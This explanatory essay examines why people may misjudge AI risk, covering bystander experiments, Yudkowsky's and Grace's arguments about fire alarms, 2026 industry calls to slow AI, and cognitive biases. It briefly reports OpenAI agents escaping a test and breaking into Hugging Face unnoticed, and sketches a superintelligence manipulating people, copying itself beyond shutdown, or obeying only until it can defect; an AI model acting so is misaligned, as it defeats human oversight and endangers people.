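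Another reason people do nothing is diffusion of responsibility, in which they know there is an emergency but leave it to someone else. In *Bystander intervention in emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants heard what sounded like a person in another room having a seizure. According to a textbook from Macmillan, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener tried to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Participants couldn't see the other supposed listeners, so they couldn't have been misled by how calm others looked.

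A large group can make up for diffusion of responsibility more easily than for pluralistic ignorance. If five people each independently had a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be 84%, about the same as for one person alone. In the smoke experiment, groups of three did much worse than people alone, probably because they misread the danger together.

### Whether bystanders help in real life

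Both experiments used small groups and artificial emergencies. For *Would I be helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues instead studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of the conflicts, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would do so by about 10%.

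That is consistent with the experiments. On average, about 16 people were watching and about four stepped in, so roughly three-quarters didn't. Philpot and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether people are less likely to help when others are present than when they are alone. They also counted small acts, such as a calming gesture, as stepping in, and their footage came mainly from nightlife areas, where some bystanders had probably been drinking.

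A fight is also easy to recognise, so pluralistic ignorance is unlikely. The danger from AI is much more like the smoke, because even experts disagree about whether there is an emergency. One bystander may be able to break up a fight, but if one AI company stops work, its rivals can carry on. The high rate of help in street fights therefore offers little reassurance about AI.

### No fire alarm for AGI

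In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He couldn't remember an alarm that had made him leave a building ever turning out to be for a real fire. Yet he thinks people respond more readily to alarms than to smoke. He attributes this to common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks people who hesitate over smoke are afraid of looking silly, even though they believe they are just unsure whether there is a fire.

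He claimed that nothing short of a working AGI would play this role for AI. Even the people who make breakthroughs often don't see them coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one.

People can also explain away any milestone that AI reaches. Some people had expected that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they learned mainly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

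Yudkowsky also described a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. One named a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, on which AI scored 50–60%, and predicted that AI wouldn't reach 80–90%. A few months later, a new method scored about 70%, which didn't prove the prediction wrong. Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that the panel's confidence about the distant future wasn't based on any real forecast.

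One reader replied that someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Wright and Fermi may therefore have judged their evidence well and still been surprised. Yudkowsky's practical point still holds, because people can't warn others about a breakthrough they don't foresee.

He advised people not to wait. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, but feels too uncertain to act, should imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do. If acting then feels easy, other people's opinions were holding them back rather than uncertainty about AI.

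### Grace's objections

Katja Grace (2021), who helps run the AI Impacts surveys, replied in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agrees that people tend to be less cautious when others are watching, but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment with an added fire alarm, participants surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when a warden in a vest told them to go. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

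These failures are a problem for the idea that alarms work by creating common knowledge. If people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure that everyone else thinks it is time to leave. Grace thinks alarms work mainly in simpler ways, by waking people up, making an unbearable noise or carrying the authority of whoever runs the building. They also give people a reason they can cite for acting. If she searched the house because she thought she smelled smoke, her friends might think her foolish, but they wouldn't if an alarm had gone off.

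Evidence of this kind already exists about AI, such as surveys of researchers, and it can persuade a few people at a time. Grace's evidence about alarms is thin, consisting largely of two films, some tweets and her own experience. But Yudkowsky's account of how alarms work also rests largely on his own experience.

Grace also questions whether fear of embarrassment explains the smoke experiment. People in the seizure study were slower to help when they believed others were listening, even though those others couldn't see them. People also freeze in company when there is nothing to fear, such as when a professor writes a wrong equation on the board and nobody corrects it. She suggests that walking out of a room can look like a bid for the others to follow, which is painful if nobody does.

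The two explanations predict different effects of saying "I'm just unreasonably cautious" while leaving. If people mainly fear looking scared, saying this should make leaving harder. If they fear a failed attempt to lead, saying it should make leaving easier, because it frees the others from having to follow. Grace suspects it would make leaving easier, but she reports no experiment on this.

Perhaps the groups weren't wrong, since the smoke was harmless and people who are alone may be too quick to worry. A student who sees two people look at the smoke and ignore it has some reason to think it is safe, so the 10% figure is less troubling than the 38% one. Grace still guesses that people face somewhat more pressure to hide fear than to show it.

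Grace's alternative to a fire alarm is a gradual process in which a few people raise a concern, put up with some embarrassment and make it easier for others to join them. She thinks concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering grew roughly this way, without a single event that convinced everybody. But people did act in both cases, so we can't learn from them how often this process is too slow. Grace admits in a footnote that she suspects it will be too slow for AI.

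### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They didn't call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

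In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared an apparent lull in AI development to a yellow flag in motor racing, when all drivers slow down and none may overtake. But AI companies had no formal agreement, and in September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to make one immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei then published his essay of 12 September in favour of slowing AI development. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with him, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). President Trump disagreed and promised that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports.

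Trump rejected a general slowdown, but his government had already held back particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another.

New models kept coming out in the autumn, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced in a second essay on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next top model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued, and the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. Amodei also called for a federal law requiring outside audits. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists a speed limit on AI's self-improvement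 among the proposals. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

### Whether the warnings worked as an alarm

Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about who would sound the alarm. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep dismissing fears of extinction until the end, but in 2026 the heads of two leading companies called for a slower pace. He also predicted that any general panic would start with something like a Hollywood film and focus on trivial dangers. The 2026 alarm followed a real attack by AI agents, and many of the people who raised it build such systems.

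Yudkowsky's central claim has held up better, since nothing that happened in 2026 persuaded everyone that it was time to act. But the claim is hard to test. Even widespread agreement might not have proved him wrong, because he allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrived.

Events fit Grace's gradual process more closely. In 2025, more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Company employees then signed their own letter, and chief executives followed with essays and endorsements. Signing alongside 1,133 colleagues risks much less embarrassment than speaking out alone.

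However, the same sequence could have occurred if people had reacted separately to the same evidence, such as the Hugging Face attack. It would help to know how many colleagues each signatory had expected to sign. If most had guessed about 100, they had badly misread one another, and pluralistic ignorance would be a good explanation for their earlier silence.

A fire alarm also works because everyone knows what to do when it rings. Grace notes that after the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima, it was hard to say what the equivalent of leaving the building would have been. Similarly, people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about what to do. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international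 slowdown with China. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027.

People could also create an alarm by agreeing in advance when to stop. Grace recommended this in 2021, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar. Companies would measure how well their models predict text and agree not to go beyond a set score until they could monitor the models properly. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that his proposal didn't specify the score and that no binding agreement existed. Better reasoning methods can also make a model more capable without changing its score, so the score might not show when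 to stop.

Everyone seemed to want someone else to act. Employees appealed to the federal government, state lawmakers appealed to the companies, and at the end of September Trump signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. Each of them may have been right that they couldn't solve the problem alone, since a company can't bind its rivals and a state can't bind other countries, so what looks like diffusion of responsibility may have a more innocent explanation.

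### What competition explains

AI companies might keep racing even if all their staff judged the danger perfectly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the companies may be safer if they slow down together, but any that slows down alone risks losing to the others. The table gives made-up values for how good each outcome is for one company.

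| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. A fire alarm wouldn't help unless it changed these scores. The companies need a way to enforce an agreement, which is why Amodei wants a law.

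Suppose the danger worries both companies so much that slowing down together is worth 5 instead of 3. Each would then prefer to slow down if it expected the other to do the same. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 5p on average and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Slowing down is better when p is above one half. Public statements could make a difference in this case, because each company needs to be confident that the other will slow down. Altman's support for Amodei may have helped a little, though it is easy to express support without acting on it.

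Anthropic's six-week delay cost more, and the company didn't wait for an agreement. OpenAI had also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. So competition doesn't rule out short pauses, at least for companies with plenty of money. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before it announced the delay.

Competition with China may also be a weaker reason to race than many people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. If American companies held back their new models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change. But delaying releases wouldn't slow research inside the American companies. Lifland thinks making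 the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so China would probably have to slow down too.

Competition is a weaker explanation for why so many employees waited until July 2026 to sign a letter like "Pacing the Frontier". Asking the government to prepare for a slowdown doesn't put a company behind its rivals, so employees could have asked years earlier. Some AI leaders did sign the 2023 statement on extinction. Other employees may have feared looking foolish or losing their jobs, or may not have worried until AI began doing so much of their own work.

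## The argument from cognitive bias

Writers often combine availability, scope insensitivity, exponential growth bias and bystander effects into a single argument that people take the danger from AI too lightly. It runs roughly like this:

1. People judge risks with mental shortcuts that lead to known errors.
2. When a disaster has never happened, those errors make it seem less likely or less important.
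3. Extinction by AI would be a disaster of this kind.
4. So people give it less weight than they should.

To conclude that people underestimate the risk, one must also assume that no other errors raise their estimates by as much. Few writers state this premise, and it is the hardest to support, because psychologists have also found errors that make dangers seem larger. The conclusion also depends on what level of risk the evidence supports. If a bias lowers someone's estimate from 20% to 10%, they are underestimating the risk only if the evidence supports a figure above 10%.

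### Three lists of biases

The best-known version of this argument is Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which covers global catastrophes in general. He took the biases he discusses from ordinary cognitive psychology because there were no experiments on existential risk yet.

Over the next decade, psychologists repeated many well-known experiments and often failed to get the original results. In a 2018 draft that he later posted as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch therefore chose five effects that he thought had held up: scope insensitivity, optimism bias, the illusion of control, escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan) and the mere-exposure effect (coming to like something through familiarity). He applied them mainly to developers. For example, a team that has worked with a system every day for a year may come to feel that it is safe. He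 cut the passage because a prospective co-author worried that AI academics wouldn't know the psychology.

Replicating an effect shows that it is real in the kind of experiment that produced it, but Critch cited no experiments on AI. He also focused on errors that increase the danger, because he didn't think exaggerated fears were holding back AI development at the time. That makes sense in a paper about safety research, but a list chosen this way can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the danger overall.

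Davies and Roy-Stang give the longest list of biases, with twenty main headings. They started from Yudkowsky's chapter and several general lists, including some from project management, and dropped biases that had weak evidence or no convincing example in AI safety. For many of the rest, they describe how the bias could make AI seem either more or less dangerous than it is. They suggest experiments on AI but did not run any.

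All three lists therefore apply general psychology to AI by analogy. Since Davies and Roy-Stang drew on Yudkowsky, the overlap between their lists isn't independent confirmation.

### Optimism bias

In 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that college students rated themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes and more likely to enjoy good luck. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that people are unrealistically optimistic.

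Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that much of this evidence could be a statistical artefact. Suppose that 5 people in 100 will get a disease, and that all 100 know for certain whether they will. They rate their own risk from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above). The 95 healthy people might answer −1, since zero is only a little below the average risk of 5%. The other five answer +3, the highest score available. The average answer is

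(95 × (−1) + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8

The group looks optimistic even though nobody has made a mistake. The scale doesn't go high enough for the five to report that their risk is 20 times the average. Small samples make the problem worse because they often miss the few people at high risk.

The same arithmetic would make people look pessimistic about rare good events, as researchers have also found. A statistical artefact explains this pattern better than a general tendency to be optimistic does.

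Studies that compare predictions with outcomes avoid this problem, and some do find optimism. Yudkowsky describes psychology students who took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer than their worst-case forecasts. If AI developers make the same mistake, they will underestimate how long it will take both to solve the alignment problem and to reach AGI, so it isn't obvious that the mistake makes them too calm about the risk.

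Weinstein's effect also doesn't apply well to extinction, because nobody can expect to be luckier than their neighbours if everyone dies. Critch suggests that developers might instead think their own system is safer than other people's. Harris and Hahn's point applies here too. If ten companies all call their systems safer than average and one goes on to cause a disaster, the other nine were right, and nobody could have told from the companies' confidence which one was wrong.

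### The illusion of control

People have an illusion of control when they expect to succeed more often than the real odds allow. Ellen Langer introduced the term in 1975. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

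Some of the choosers may simply have dreaded selling a winning ticket they had picked themselves. But the evidence for the effect doesn't depend on this experiment, since Critch cites a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 others. A bigger difficulty is that nobody has any control over a lottery, so people can only overestimate their control, whereas AI developers have a good deal of control over their systems and could overestimate or underestimate it.

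Davies and Roy-Stang suggest a direct test in which people would play an online game with several AI partners, then rate how much control they had over each. One partner would always follow instructions, another would do so 90% of the time, and so on. Ratings well above the true figures would be evidence of an illusion of control. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that this design can't capture the possibility that a cunning AI might obey until it had a chance to do otherwise.

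They also cite evidence that the illusion gets stronger under stress and competition, and AI companies face a lot of both. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026, neither OpenAI nor the company the agents attacked knew at first. This suggests overconfidence, but a single failure is weak evidence, because a team that correctly gives its safeguards a 95% chance of holding will still see them fail in about one test out of 20. Companies could find out whether they are overconfident by writing down that chance before each test and comparing their estimates with the results.

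### Biases that could exaggerate the danger

Paul Slovic found in surveys that people rate a hazard as riskier when they dread it, especially if it could kill many people at once and they have no control over it. Nuclear power is the classic example, and superintelligence has both features. Dread can also make people avoid thinking about a hazard. Davies and Roy-Stang describe an "ostrich effect", in which people avoid bad news even when it would be useful to them.

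Fiction may raise estimates too. In an experiment Yudkowsky describes, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 15 and 45% for those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the wheel was irrelevant. Yudkowsky infers that a whole film about killer robots could have a larger effect. But the world usually survives in such films, so they might make people expect both an AI attack and a human victory.

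Repetition makes claims more believable, even to people who know better. Someone who keeps seeing headlines about extinction may come to believe them regardless of the evidence. Similarly, an AI company could persuade people that its products are safe by repeating the claim often enough.

General feelings about a technology also affect how risky it seems. In experiments, people who were told only about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power also changed their estimates of its risks. Yudkowsky thinks this bias once kept him from worrying about AI at all, because he expected more from it than from any other technology. About half of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, so the bias might raise the public's estimates of extinction risk while lowering those of people who love working on AI.

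The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In the original experiment, 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. 89% of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made a similar error in the early 1980s. One group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would then break down. Another group estimated the probability of the breakdown alone, and gave a lower figure.

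Detailed stories about AI taking over deserve distrust because each added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to be true. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has only about a 35% chance of coming true (0.9¹⁰). Detailed reassurances have the same weakness, such as the claim that AI will be safe because five separate safeguards will all work.

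People make the opposite mistake when something could happen in many ways. If there were seven independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 52%. In an experiment with the same odds, people preferred to bet on seven successes in a row at 90% each, which has a 48% chance, over at least one success in seven tries at 10% each. Yudkowsky argues that people will underestimate the danger of extinction because it has many possible causes. Someone could therefore give too much probability to one vivid story about AI and too little to all the possible stories together. AI researchers' answers fit this, since their median estimate was higher for disaster through loss of control than for disaster from AI in general.

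### Whether superintelligence gets too much attention

Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that superintelligence may also attract more worry than it deserves. They compare it with the Siberian tiger, which gets far more sympathy than an endangered mole-rat. Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, is a thrilling enemy, while climate change mostly seems like bad weather to people in rich countries. They draw on Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more fear of Skynet leaves less worry for the climate.

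They distinguish between worrying more because of new evidence and worrying more for any other reason, such as a well-made film. They accept that ChatGPT was new evidence that justified a little more worry, but think some of the increase came from the films.

That is plausible, but they offer no data on how much of the worry came from each. They also say they haven't tried to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate nobody can say that people worry about it too much. Since they published in March 2025, people have also had more evidence to react to, including the attack by OpenAI's agents. AI also doesn't seem to have crowded out many other concerns by November 2026, when voters put the cost of living far ahead of it.

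### What a list of biases can't show

Counting the biases on each side wouldn't settle the matter, because their sizes could differ greatly. Suppose that three biases each halve a person's estimate of the risk, and a fourth multiplies it by ten. The result is

½ × ½ × ½ × 10 = 1.25

times the estimate they would otherwise have made. Three of the four biases lower the estimate, yet the person ends up overestimating. Nobody has measured these factors for AI, and real biases probably don't combine this neatly.

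Showing that someone is biased also proves less than it seems to. If a sceptic would dismiss the danger whether or not it was real, their dismissal is not evidence for or against the danger. The same is true of a warning from a campaigner who would give it whatever the facts were.

Yudkowsky himself warns that learning about biases can make people more biased against arguments they dislike, because it gives them new objections to use against opponents. He describes experiments in which students looked harder for flaws in political arguments they disliked, and those who knew most about politics did so more than the others. He advises readers to look for factual errors in an argument first, and says that if there are none, the psychology of the person who made it hardly matters.

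Experts also say they disagree about the facts and forecasts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over what will happen and what causes what. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

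Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said on one podcast, and those people may hold their views for reasons they didn't give. Bias could easily influence a forecast, but other people can check the forecast against events without knowing whether it did.

### Sceptics' arguments

Many sceptics give reasons that have nothing to do with psychology. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), sets out several of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), reconstructs three common sceptical arguments from the press and rejects all of them. Neither group of authors is entirely neutral, since Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

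Richards and colleagues argue that people would have many chances to stop a hostile AI. It would need people to supply its electricity, make its chips and repair its data centres, so it would have good reason to keep them alive. It would stop needing them only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to shipping, but robots are improving much more slowly than software. People could also keep AI away from weapons of mass destruction.

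Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to places where nobody could switch it off. They think the best time to stop it is before anyone builds it. But developers would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and no leading company joined the pause that the 2023 letter called for.

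The reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as better than people at almost everything. Intelligence alone doesn't build a chip factory, so AI's physical dependence on people is a strong objection to the idea of sudden extinction. It is a weaker objection to a permanent loss of control, because an AI that needed human workers could keep them alive without giving them any say. The events of 2026 partly support each side, since two companies paused some of their work but people were slow to notice the attack in July.

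Richards and colleagues also deny that cleverer species naturally wipe out others. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This is a good answer to the idea that intelligence alone decides which species survive. But it also shows that some species can destroy others without hunting them or meaning them harm, which is close to what people fear from an AI with badly chosen goals.

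Richards and colleagues also compare the case for acting on AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every other problem. They are right to reject that reasoning, but the case for acting doesn't need it. Even if extinction is only finitely bad, a 1% chance that everyone alive will die is an enormous danger, while a one-in-a-billion chance is a very small one. The case therefore depends on the probability, which they call extremely low without giving a number.

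The argument about distraction concerns priorities rather than probability. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and laws aimed at superintelligence may get in the way of other goals. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading but also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They point out that in September 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This shows that politicians still deal with present harms, but because of the veto, it doesn't show that they can deal with present harms and catastrophic risk together.

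Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, foolish or malicious, so guarding against those familiar failings would be enough. They answer that this is true but useless if every mistake counts as a human failing. If only some mistakes count, they say, people have to study how a superintelligence might cause a disaster to find out which ones matter.

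### Remedies

Researchers have tested several ways of reducing biases, though mostly on quiz questions and invented cases. The first and last rows of the table come from Yudkowsky's chapter and the others from Davies and Roy-Stang.

| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training in calibration, with feedback | True answers outside a range people were 98% sure of | 34% | 19% |
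| Paying for correct answers | Conjunction errors about Linda | 58% | 33% |
| Consulting two other people | Conjunction errors about Linda | 58% | 17% |
| Telling people to ignore hindsight | Share who blamed a city for not foreseeing a flood | 57% | 56% |

Even after training, the correct answers fell outside people's ranges far more often than the 2% they were aiming for. The flood experiment shows that a simple warning may have no effect. People who knew the flood had happened were much more likely to call it foreseeable, whether or not the researchers had warned them against this mistake.

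A remedy can also work for one bias and fail for another. Payment reduced errors about Linda but made no difference in the wheel of fortune experiment. Davies and Roy-Stang, however, cite a later study in which payment reduced a similar error in forecasts. Listing reasons why one's first answer might be wrong, known as considering the opposite, has reduced both this type of error and hindsight bias.

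In the closest test on extinction, Coleman and colleagues trained people in multiplication. The training lowered people's estimates of the risk but did not change their priorities. Nobody knows whether the lower estimates are closer to the truth, so the training may have made people more careful without making them more accurate.

Other remedies remain proposals. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that team members write down their views on a safety problem before hearing anyone else's, and that each policymaker see a list of options in a different order. Social media companies could track how often each user has seen similar posts about AI and let users choose to see fewer. Agar and Vilaça recommend "imagination insurance", which means first asking people all over the world how humanity might end, and then deciding which dangers deserve the most worry.

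Anyone with a view on AI could write down what they expect by 2030, why they expect it, and what would change their mind. This takes little effort, and in laboratory studies, seeing their earlier reasoning again made people less prone to hindsight bias. Without a record, people may later remember having expected whatever happened, whether or not they were worried about AI.
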